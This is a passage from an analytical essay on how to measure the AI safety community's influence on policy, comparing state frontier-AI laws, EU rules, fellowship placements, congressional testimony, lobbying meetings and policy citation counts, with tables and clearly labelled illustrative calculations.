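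After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, Wiener introduced SB 53. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored the earlier bill, sponsored this one too, along with the Secure AI Project. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group among the opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with laws of their own.

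### From SB 1047 to Illinois

The table compares the main provisions of the four bills. The SB 1047 entries use the June 2024 version, and the New York entries use the RAISE Act as amended in 2026.

| Provision | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training, with reasonable assurance against critical harm | Published, with the developer choosing the standard | Close to California's | Close to California's |
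| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Sooner than in California | Required |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30% | Civil penalties, not tied to cost | Civil penalties | Up to $1M, then $3M |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No, though an earlier version had it | No |

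Safety plans survived everywhere, but in a weaker form. SB 1047 would have required developers to show, before training, that their tests and safeguards gave "reasonable assurance" against disasters such as a mass-casualty attack. SB 53 requires them to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but sets no particular standard. Newsom wrote in his veto message on SB 1047 that "safety protocols must be adopted". Both he and the bill's sponsors wanted this provision, so it was the one most likely to last.

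California lengthened the deadline for reporting incidents and probably narrowed the definition of an incident. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By the time the bill became law, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute was complaining of a loophole in that definition, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. She preferred New York's bill, under which developers would report incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm.

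The Assembly committee wanted to add yearly audits to SB 53, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. The enacted law doesn't require audits, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Illinois then became the first state to require them, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the start date as January 2028, the same as in SB 1047.

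It is hard to name one group that won on the Illinois bill. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, while TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, Capitol News Illinois reported. Legislators amended the audit rules to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI (presumably the Secure AI Project), according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments specified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect companies' secrets.

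The penalties shrank the most. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, so a fine of 10% of that cost could have reached at least $10 million for a first violation, and a 30% fine at least $30 million for later ones. The Illinois limits are $1 million and $3 million. SB 1047's sponsors had lost ground even before the veto. *Guide to SB 1047*, a summary by the commentator thezvi, explains that in a later version of the bill, fines applied only if a developer's failure to take reasonable care caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the trade groups had argued that liability would stifle small companies, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

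SB 53 did not include the earlier requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics had called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The Assembly committee proposed a much milder version, in which developers would disclose whether they could shut a model down.

New York came close to enacting the ban on risky releases. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments removed the ban. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) finds that the changes moved the act closer to California's law,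 and IAPP's *The new frontier* calls the speed of this alignment remarkable.

### Applying both methods to the state laws

The final text of New York's RAISE Act has a good deal in common with California's SB 53, which safety groups had sponsored, but the Californian approach replaced a stronger one in earlier versions of the bill. A researcher who compared only the final texts might mistake this overlap for a second win for those groups. To see what was replaced, the researcher has to compare each version of the RAISE Act with SB 53.

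Matching text in two bills may come from a shared source. In California, both of Wiener's bills set their threshold at 10^26 computing operations, and 13 words of the definition, beginning with "using a quantity of computing power", are identical. A search for shared runs of five, eight or ten words would count them as reuse. But President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI has the same 13 words, so the match doesn't show that the sponsors of SB 1047 supplied any text of their own. The community may still deserve some credit for the threshold, because Jason Matheny said that same month that RAND's analyses informed a coming executive action. Comparing bills can't show whether those analyses produced the threshold.

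The phrase "safety and security protocol" also appears in both bills, even though the duty attached to it changed. A detector gives a term a full score even if the legislator who kept it removed its force. The audits in the Illinois law may also have less force than the term suggests. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes them as yearly checks by an independent party on whether a developer complies. If the developer largely sets its own standard, as in California, an audit will mostly show whether it kept its own promises.

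Preference attainment handles changes of this kind better, because a partly adopted request can get half a point. Suppose the six provisions in the table are the requests of SB 1047's sponsors. SB 53 earns half a point each for safety plans, incident reports and penalties, and nothing for the rest, so it scores 1.5 out of 6, or 25%. The Illinois law earns the same points plus a full point for audits, so it scores 2.5 out of 6, or 42%. On these numbers, the sponsors recovered in a different state some of what they had lost in 2024.

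The result depends heavily on which list of requests is used. If the list came from SB 53 as the Assembly committee wanted to amend it, the main requests would be safety plans, a report on each new model, incident reports, whistleblower protection and audits. The enacted law kept all but the audits, so the score would be 80%. Two of SB 53's three sponsors had also sponsored the vetoed bill, yet they appear unsuccessful on one list and successful on the other. They may have lowered their demands after the veto because they had learned what Newsom would accept, in which case the 80% partly measures how well they predicted his decision.

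Opponents who wanted none of the six provisions score 75% on SB 53, because their list is the reverse of the sponsors', and 100% on SB 1047, because it was vetoed. Some companies may have scored higher than either side on SB 53 without asking for much. Transformer pointed out that the law mainly required a few powerful companies to publish safety policies and model cards (summaries of a model's performance and risks) that most of them already published, and to follow their own policies. A company that wanted a law matching its existing practice got almost exactly that.

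For this reason a high score isn't proof of influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of public comments to federal agencies, cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's wishes without the group having captured the regulator. It also reports that computer analyses of large numbers of comments find at best weak links between commenters' requests and the final rules. Those analyses cover federal agencies, though, and a governor who negotiates with a bill's author may pay more attention to particular groups.

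A researcher can avoid the problem of changing lists by scoring a law against principles that no lobby group wrote. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) does something like this and finds that SB 53 aligns only partly or vaguely with its principles. It also finds that SB 1047 would have scored higher on several of them because of its audits, regulatory board and limits on release. This agrees with the low score on the 2024 list, but it measures how strong the law is, not who was responsible for its strength.

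### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. In November 2023, during negotiations over the text, the French, German and Italian governments pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on these models. This suited Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two European developers that feared binding duties would burden them. The Future of Life Institute had campaigned for binding rules.

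Both sides got something they wanted. Since August 2025, providers of the models with the greatest potential for harm have had a legal duty to assess and reduce risks. The European Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, dated 10 July 2025 according to Stanford HAI, which covers transparency, copyright and safety. On whether the duties should be binding, the Future of Life Institute scores 1. The three governments score perhaps 0.5, since companies did get a code, although it supplements the law rather than replacing it.

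The companies did better on publication requirements. Transformer notes that the code obliges signatories to develop safety frameworks and model cards but not to publish them in full, whereas publication is the central duty under SB 53. Most of the leading AI companies signed the code, but Meta refused, which could mean that the code asked for more than Meta wanted. Meta must still comply with the underlying law.

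Film, music and publishing groups did worse than either AI companies or safety groups. In late July 2025, 38 creative-industry bodies jointly condemned the way the EU was carrying out the act, which they said favoured model developers. Comparing only AI companies with safety groups would make the result look like a compromise between the two. The creative groups' complaint suggests that the companies clearly won on copyright, and the safety groups may have had no strong view on it.

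Comparing lobbyists' submissions with the code would also miss one of the main ways safety ideas could enter the text. Yoshua Bengio, who warned publicly about AI risk in 2023, chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the code. He and his fellow drafters could add a safety proposal that no one had submitted.

### The Great American AI Act

Both methods are hardest to apply to the Great American AI Act, the draft federal bill that safety groups campaigned against. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published the nearly 300-page draft in 2026. According to Leicht, it would turn the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and make them easier to enforce. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and give it more money. In return, industry would get preemption, a federal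 override of many state laws on AI development.

Based on Leicht's description, a text-reuse analysis would probably find strong links between the draft and the state laws. The safety provisions would also match the 2024 list well. Yet one of the groups that opposed the draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that left out the safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. The group is connected to the Public First network.

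Suppose the draft granted five of a group's six safety requests, for a score of 83%. If avoiding federal preemption of state laws is a seventh request with the same weight, and the draft denied it, the score falls to 71%, which still looks like success. Preemption would have to count four times as much as any other request to lower the score to 50%. If a group thinks preemption makes any bill unacceptable, no average can represent its view, and the researcher has to record the bill as a loss whatever else is in it.

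A second difficulty is deciding what to compare the draft with. California, New York and Illinois already had frontier laws or were about to, so the draft's gains are mainly in the other states and in stronger enforcement. Its drawbacks include the loss of laws that states might have passed later. If the groups were waiting for a better bill, as Leicht believes, their opposition is weak evidence of how much they liked the safety provisions in this one.

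AI safety groups are also allied with unions, child-safety groups and populists, and Leicht doubts that most of these allies would accept preemption in exchange for narrow rules on AI safety. An AI safety group's public position could therefore reflect the terms of the alliance more than its own ranking of the provisions. Leicht liked the draft, though, and the groups might explain their positions differently.

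If Congress passed a similar bill over the groups' objections, researchers measuring text reuse could credit them with a law they had fought. The groups' resistance might instead have been their greatest influence if it led Congress to return with a better bill. Detecting that influence would require comparing the two drafts, and even then the improvement might have had another cause.

### When passing a law isn't enough

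Both methods measure only a law's text, but its effect also depends on who applies it. Linder and colleagues note that identical legislative language will probably lead to different policies in different states, because officials and courts use their discretion. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, and an amendment clarified that private citizens can't sue under it. If a future attorney general had no interest in enforcing it, the law would keep its 42% score but have little effect. The audits don't begin until 2028, so nobody can yet judge how thorough they will be.

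Shares are hard to interpret because the number of AI laws has grown quickly. Stanford HAI counts fewer than 10 AI-related laws passed by American states in 2020 and 150 in 2025. If a group got one law passed in each of those years, its share would have fallen from more than 10% to less than 1%, even if none of its proposals had been defeated. SB 53 and the RAISE Act together make up at most 1.3% of the 2025 total.

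In discussing similar counts for countries, HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. Many of the other laws also have little to do with the community's aims. Utah's rules for mental-health chatbots and California's rules on labelling AI-generated content affect efforts to pass a law on catastrophic risk only by taking up legislators' time. It is more useful to count the state laws that impose safety duties on frontier developers. There were three by July 2026, and a group from the community had sponsored or sought changes to at least two of them.

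## What do government posts, testimony and meetings show?

Conversations leave few traces in the text of a law, so journalists and campaigners have also counted the people who work in government, testify to it or meet its officials. These counts measure access rather than influence.

### Counting posts

Members of the AI safety community have held several kinds of government post. Some are fellows who work in a legislator's office or an agency while a nonprofit pays them. Others work at government AI institutes, as staff who test models or directors who decide what to test. Others advise on expert panels, usually part-time. A few politicians who focus on AI risk have also won elections, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel in 2026.

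Even for a single programme, the total depends on whether one counts everyone ever placed or only those in post at one time. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a job advert that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, with 35 more in 2026, its largest cohort, which makes at least 115 people. Placements last only a year or two, so far fewer serve at once. If about 20 fellows started in each earlier year, between 35 and 55 would be in post once the 2026 cohort began work.

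A count of current fellows also leaves out former fellows who stayed in policy or government. By July 2026, over 90% of former fellows had gone on to full-time jobs in those fields, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Founders Pledge had earlier reported 100%. Former fellows may therefore now outnumber current ones, and some probably have more authority than they did as fellows.

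It is harder to say whether these posts belong to the community. The Washington Examiner reports that Horizon received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, on top of Open Philanthropy's initial $2.9 million. But past fellows have worked at the State Department, on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party and at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and some specialise in biotechnology. Counting posts by who funds the fellows would therefore give a larger number than counting them by what each fellow believes.

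### The fellows in Congress

Politico's 2023 investigation counted fellows by their funder, Open Philanthropy, and Lazzaro's summary of it lists where they worked. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping then majority leader Chuck Schumer run Congress's inquiry into AI regulation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, a senior member of the Judiciary Committee who was planning licences for AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, which help to write AI rules.

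Several of the dozen worked with the few senators leading on AI, so the group had more access than a dozen people placed at random across Congress and the agencies would have had. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people on loan to the government.

Horizon rejects the charge that it uses fellows to pursue an agenda. It told the Washington Examiner in 2025 that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions" and that host offices direct the fellows' work entirely. It also denied screening applicants for their beliefs. A person close to the institute added that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and had published essays against its apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation. That person is obviously loyal to Horizon, but anyone can check the essays, which are public. Even without screening,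 people who worry about AI risk may be more likely to apply.

The best case for a link between a government post and a policy concerns chips. While Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was hosting a Horizon fellow, his office and Elizabeth Warren's drafted letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. It got as far as the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The AI safety community has long called for tight chip controls. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

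Banks may have wanted a fellow because he already cared about China and chips, and Blumenthal because he already cared about licensing. To separate the fellows' influence from the offices' existing interests, researchers could compare offices that hosted a fellow with similar offices that asked for one and didn't get one. If the hosts then sponsored more bills on AI risk, the fellows probably had some effect. Horizon presumably knows which offices asked and didn't get one, but no such comparison appears to be public.

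Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Working with both parties gives the programme some protection if the majority changes, and makes it look less tied to one party than some critics suppose.

### Posts after 2023

In 2024 Politico described a new wave of lobbyists gaining the upper hand in Washington. IBM and Meta led a loosely coordinated campaign, with support from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu's shift in position was one sign of the change. In 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he told Politico that he would need to know exactly what threat a law was meant to stop.

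In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lawmakers and lobbyists also said that the industry's campaign had succeeded, and pointed to the lack of progress on any bill to regulate AI. That is weak evidence, because most bills fail regardless of who lobbies on them. The number of organisations lobbying on AI also fits this account poorly. According to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, it rose by more than 190% in 2023, to 460, and then barely moved, reaching 462 in 2024 (possibly a figure for part of the year). The jump therefore came in the year of the community's best-known successes. Horizon's programme, meanwhile, kept growing. If the industry did become more influential than the community in 2024, neither the number of organisations lobbying nor the number of Horizon fellows would have reflected it.

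Fellowships cost much less than AI lobbying. A standard fellow receives $130,000 a year plus $20,000 in stipends, so a cohort of 35 costs a little over $5 million a year in pay. That is about 4% of what was spent on AI lobbying in 2025, which reached a record $130 million according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Fellows work in the office full-time and don't have to ask for a meeting as lobbyists do, but they are supposed to do what the senator wants, while lobbyists can push for what their clients want.

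The government institutes changed in ways that a staff count would miss. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Staff kept the same jobs when each institute was renamed, but their governments had given them different priorities. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, had already left in February and later joined Anthropic. The Great American AI Act would have given the American body more money, so the safety groups' campaign against the draft may have lost the community the kind of posts it had once asked for.

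### Who testifies

Witnesses at congressional hearings are easier to count because they are all publicly listed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found 5 witnesses at hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. It gives their backgrounds for each two-year Congress.

| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
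| 116th (2019–20) | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| 117th (2021–22) | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 119th (2025 only) | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses testifying to Congress about AI, but the "other" category, which includes civil society and nonprofits, is one percentage point larger. Academia's share has fallen sharply, but 15% of 102 witnesses is about 15 people, three times the number of witnesses from all sectors in 2017. Academics therefore have more chances to warn Congress about AI than they did in 2017, despite their smaller share.

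None of these columns corresponds to the AI safety community, because they sort witnesses by employer. In July 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warned a Senate subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal of severe risks from advanced AI. They count as one industry witness and two academics, so none of them is counted under "other", while that column may include many people who have never thought about catastrophic risk. To count the community's witnesses, somebody would have to read the testimony and code each witness by what he or she asked for.

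Committee chairs also choose most of the witnesses. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025, whereas Democrats had run the Senate in 2023 and 2024, so the change in control may explain part of industry's rise. The choice of witnesses depends on the subject of the hearing too. From 2017 to 2025, 113 witnesses came to hearings on general AI governance, where the community's concerns are most likely to come up, and 74 to hearings on national security and defence. The rest discussed subjects such as finance, health and education.

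### Meetings in Brussels

Campaigners often say that in 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission as civil society did. The figure comes from *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The report found 97 meetings on AI with senior Commission officials that year, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) gives industry's share as 86%.

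The report came out in November, so its count doesn't cover the full year. It covers only senior officials, and "civil society" includes groups mainly concerned with discrimination, surveillance or copyright. The AI safety community's meetings are among the 12, so its share is at most roughly 12%, unless one of its members attended as an academic.

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted meetings with members of the European Parliament. It took the meetings that members had registered up to 12 October 2023, selected those whose title or related file mentioned AI in any language, and classified the visitors using public information. In 2023, industry had 185 of the 277 AI meetings, or 67%, and civil society had about 10%. From 2019 to 2022, the shares were 56% and 13%. Industry therefore went from roughly four meetings for every civil society meeting to nearly seven.

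Lobbying of the European Parliament peaked in March 2023, with 67 meetings, and the Parliament later dropped the idea of treating every general-purpose model as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this to the lobbying, but the Parliament's negotiators had proposed the high-risk rule that same month, which gave companies a good reason to ask for meetings. The Parliament still voted for duties on the makers of these models, over the companies' objections, and a version of those duties became law. Having seven times as many meetings evidently didn't get companies seven times the result, and officials may have had little left to learn by a tenth meeting with Google.

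Later figures cover all subjects rather than AI, and they vary with the officials included.

- The Commission's lobby meetings from December 2024 to early April 2025 numbered 5,813, and 16% of them were with NGOs, as Trindade Pereira (2025), in *Who has the Commission had meetings with*, reported.
- In meetings with the commissioners' own offices, NGOs' share fell from 22% in Ursula von der Leyen's first term to 16%, according to The Good Lobby (2026). Companies and trade associations had 69%, a little over four times as much.
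- Among 13 commissioners working on the "simplification" of EU rules in 2025, business had 84% of meetings and civil society 7.8%, The Good Lobby reports from a later Corporate Europe Observatory study. That is almost eleven to one.

Comparing the 97 meetings of 2023 with the 5,813 would overstate the growth in access, because the two figures cover different subjects and the public database has expanded. In April 2025 it began to include meetings with the Commission's managers as well as its top officials (Kergueno 2025, *New data, more corporate access?*). Lobbying did increase, though. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* puts the number of full-time technology lobbyists in Brussels at 890, up from 699 in 2023. In the first half of 2025, companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission, many of them about AI rules.

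A seat on a drafting panel can give someone more influence than any of these meetings. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission led the work on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, and more than 1,000 participants gave feedback, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. A count of participants would treat Bengio, one of the 13, the same as someone who only gave feedback. Campaign groups complained that the big companies still had privileged access, so the 13 experts weren't the only people with influence.

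### What a connection is worth

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) finds that Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue on average when that senator left office. They knew as much about Congress as before, so the drop is a reasonable estimate of what clients had been paying for the contact. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees.

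The study measures what clients will pay former staff for access, and clients may overrate what a contact can do for them. Most fellows also don't sell their access. But the study supports giving more weight to posts near powerful legislators in any count, and no longer counting a post once its holder or the legislator leaves.

Some officials leave government for AI companies and take their contacts with them. Cédric O was France's digital minister before he became a co-founding adviser to Mistral. He then wrote that the AI Act's provisions on foundation models would be "counterproductive". Counting him as a government voice, or assuming that a former official would defend regulation, would have put him on the wrong side of the debate.

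### Weighting posts by authority and time

For example, an index could weight each government post on AI by its authority, with illustrative weights of 10 for the head of an institute, 3 for a committee aide who drafts bills and 1 for a fellow. It would multiply each weight by the number of months a community member held the post that year, then compare the total with the total for all AI posts in government, counting each as filled for the whole year.

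| | Weight | Community, year 1 | All posts, year 1 | Community, year 4 | All posts, year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute heads | 10 | 1 for 12 months | 4 | 1 for 3 months | 10 |
| Committee aides | 3 | 2 for 12 months | 12 | 3 for 12 months | 30 |
| Fellows | 1 | 5 for 12 months | 24 | 16 for 6 months | 60 |
| Number of posts | | 8 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Weighted months | | 252 | 1,200 | 234 | 3,000 |

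The community's posts have more than doubled, from 8 to 20, but their share of all posts was 20% in both years. Their weighted share has fallen from 21% to 7.8%.

The community's share fell mostly because the total grew. If the government had created no new posts, the community's 234 weighted months would still be 19.5% of the 1,200. One institute head left after three months, perhaps for an AI company, which lowered the community's share by three percentage points, as much as losing 15 fellows who would each have served six months.

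The weights are guesses, but the share falls under other weights too, because the community's new posts are mostly junior and short-term. If institute heads count for 3 instead of 10, it falls from 19% to 10%, and if they count for 30, it falls from 23% to 5%. The estimate also depends on a guess about how many fellows support the community's aims. If only half do, which Horizon's account of their varied opinions makes plausible, the share falls from 18.5% to 6.2%.

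The choice of which posts to count in the total can matter more than any of this. Some of the 60 new posts may belong to officials who buy chatbots for their departments and will never work on safety rules. Excluding 10 such aides and 20 such fellows would raise the year-4 share from 7.8% to 9.8%, which is still less than half the community's year-1 share.

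## What do citations in government documents show?

Officials who use a safety group's paper sometimes cite it, and the citation stays on record after people forget the briefing that led to it. Citations can also reveal borrowing that a search for shared wording misses. But officials cite papers for several reasons, and citation databases include many documents that officials didn't write.

### How Overton counts citations

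Many researchers use Overton, a searchable index of policy documents that launched in 2019. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined a June 2025 version with about 17.5 million documents. Overton's software finds text in each document that resembles a reference, extracts details such as the title and year, and searches for a match in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications. A match supplies the paper's DOI, a permanent identifier that most journals assign to their articles. References to other policy documents count only if Overton has indexed those documents too.

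Overton defines a policy document broadly, as anything written mainly for or by policymakers that a policy-focused organisation publishes, including papers from think tanks and campaign groups.

| Source type | Number of sources | Share of all documents | Share of its documents that cite research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 1,136 | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 125 | 8.0% | 20.9% |
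| Think tanks | 1,244 | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Other, such as NGOs and open repositories | 29 | 0.3% | 68.3% |

Governments publish most of the policy documents in Overton but rarely cite research, so they account for only about half of the documents that cite it. This is a serious problem for measuring the AI safety community's influence, because the community has its own think tanks. If one safety group cites another's paper, Overton may record a policy citation even if no official has read either document.

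Removing the think tanks doesn't completely solve the problem, because Overton classifies a document by where it found it, not by who wrote it. Britain's technology ministry published the *International AI Safety Report* in 2025, but Yoshua Bengio was the lead author. A count by source would attribute the references he and his co-authors chose to the British government.

Coverage is also uneven. American documents make up 40% of the index, and English-language documents supply 83% of the references to research. The index has few documents from Asia, Africa and Latin America compared with Europe and North America. Japan is an exception, ranking fourth in documents after the United States, the intergovernmental organisations and Spain, but Overton finds few references in them. Murat and colleagues think this is partly a technical failure, since the software works best on Western-style references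 and local literature often has no DOI. They say the same about China, whose documents in the index come mostly from local governments. A low count for Japan or China is therefore weak evidence that officials there ignore AI safety research.

The software is also designed to risk missing a reference rather than record a false one. This probably leads to a larger undercount for the safety community than for a medical faculty, because the community publishes much of its work as reports, web pages and forum posts. A reference to a think-tank report counts as a policy reference if Overton has indexed the report, but a reference to a blog post probably doesn't count. Researchers who look only at scholarly references would miss both.

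### How often governments cite any research

Most research is not cited in policy documents. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, searched the June 2020 version of Overton for citations to 18.3 million papers from 2010 to 2019. Only 3.9% had been cited. The rate was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities and 0.93% in mathematics and computer science. These figures include citations by think tanks, so the rate for government documents alone must be lower.

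A technical safety paper with a single policy citation has therefore done better than about 99% of papers in its field, while one citation is much less unusual for a paper on AI governance. At these rates, if an institute published 100 computer science papers, the expected number with a policy citation would be about one. If it published 100 social science papers instead, the expected number would be about 12, even if its work was no better. The community's non-technical staff have grown faster than its technical staff, so some growth in its policy citations would be likely for this reason alone.

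Citations also take years to accumulate. By June 2020, 6.5% of papers from 2010 had at least one, compared with 0.8% of papers from 2019. A safety paper published in 2025 may be too new to have been cited.

The choice of database matters about as much. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2022), in *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?*, found Overton citations for nearly 5% of the papers in Scopus, a large index of research. They contrast this with a rate of 1.12% in a study using data from Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research outside journals. The two studies covered different years and different sets of papers, but Overton's broader coverage probably explains much of the gap. Overton has also grown, from 2.73 million documents in June 2020 to 17.5 million in June 2025. Searches for a group's work on those two dates would probably show a large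 increase even if officials had not changed their citation habits. Comparing two years therefore requires searching for both in the same version of the database.

### From a count to a share

A sound measure uses only government documents and allows for growth in how much governments write about AI:

citation share in a year = citations to the community's work ÷ all citations to work on AI

Both numbers come from government documents published in that year. The researcher removes self-citations from both, meaning citations by people or organisations to their own work. This matters if the community includes government institutes that test AI models, because their staff will naturally cite their earlier papers. The researcher has to settle the list of the community's works before counting. RAND, for example, publishes on many subjects, so the researcher would have to select its reports on AI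 risk.

In this invented example, the community's citations triple but its share halves.

| | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All citations to the community's work in the database | 50 | 240 |
| Minus those in think-tank and NGO papers | 26 | 150 |
| Minus self-citations in government documents | 4 | 30 |
| Citations that count | 20 | 60 |
| All citations to work on AI in government documents, without self-citations | 200 | 1,200 |
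| Community's share | 10% | 5% |

The threefold rise, from 20 to 60, is a better guide to how much officials used the group's work than the almost fivefold rise in its citations, from 50 to 240. The group could still truthfully report the larger rise to impress donors. The fall in share suggests that officials also had far more advice from other people, which matters most when that advice concerns the same decision. If many of the 1,200 citations come from documents about office software or medical imaging, the fall is weak evidence about the community's standing on catastrophic risk.

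One long report can also distort the result. Lee and Yoon (2026), in *The Selective Use of Physics Knowledge in Policy*, studied 757 policy documents that cite physics papers. They gave every document the same total weight by counting each paper as 1/n if the document cites n papers. Suppose that 60 of the 1,200 citations in year 4, or 5%, are to the community's work. A single report makes 600 of the citations, including 48 to the community. The other 600 come from 60 short documents with ten references each, and only 12 are to the community. The community's average share per document is then about 2.1% instead of 5%. If every document in year 1 gave the community a tenth of its references, the community's share has fallen by almost four-fifths on this measure.

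Neither version is clearly right. The long report should count for more than a two-page notice if every minister's adviser reads it. But if members of the community wrote it, the 2.1% better reflects what other officials chose to cite.

### What commenters offer to regulators

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before making it final. They also ask for comments when they want information. Anybody can reply, and many organisations attach long documents full of references. Tran and colleagues used these documents to study what evidence people present to regulators.

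Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for terms such as "frontier model" and "artificial intelligence". From 208 results they kept 40 dockets, each a file on one proposed rule or request for information. All 40 were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a white paper. The dockets came from ten agencies and had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the references. Compared with hand-labelled comments, its output scored between 0.81 and 0.86 for references, where 1 would be perfect.

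Companies wrote the most comments of any group (709) but cited surprisingly little. The table gives each group's citation rate relative to companies, for comments of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
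| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 |

The figure of 5.6 for government bodies is very uncertain, with a plausible range from about 2 to 14. Trade associations didn't differ reliably from companies in how often they cited research, but they cited legal sources more than three times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write from experience and leave the legal case to their associations.

At least for written comments, these results give little support to scholars' worry that AI companies might overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else could check. Companies can still supply such information in private meetings.

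Tran and colleagues go further and call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning that they widen the range of options before officials, because they cite many kinds of source. That conclusion is weaker, because a campaign group could cite news stories, statutes and journal articles that all favour one policy. As Tran and colleagues acknowledge, the data don't record what each comment asked for, so they can't show whether its sources widened the options.

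About 54% of the citations were to websites and only 20% to research articles, so a count of scholarly references would have missed most of the evidence that commenters offered. Of the references to research, 42% were to preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. About 44% of the distinct preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. All types of commenter cited preprints at similar rates after allowing for comment length and repeat commenters, so the AI safety community's habit of publishing preprints doesn't set it apart.

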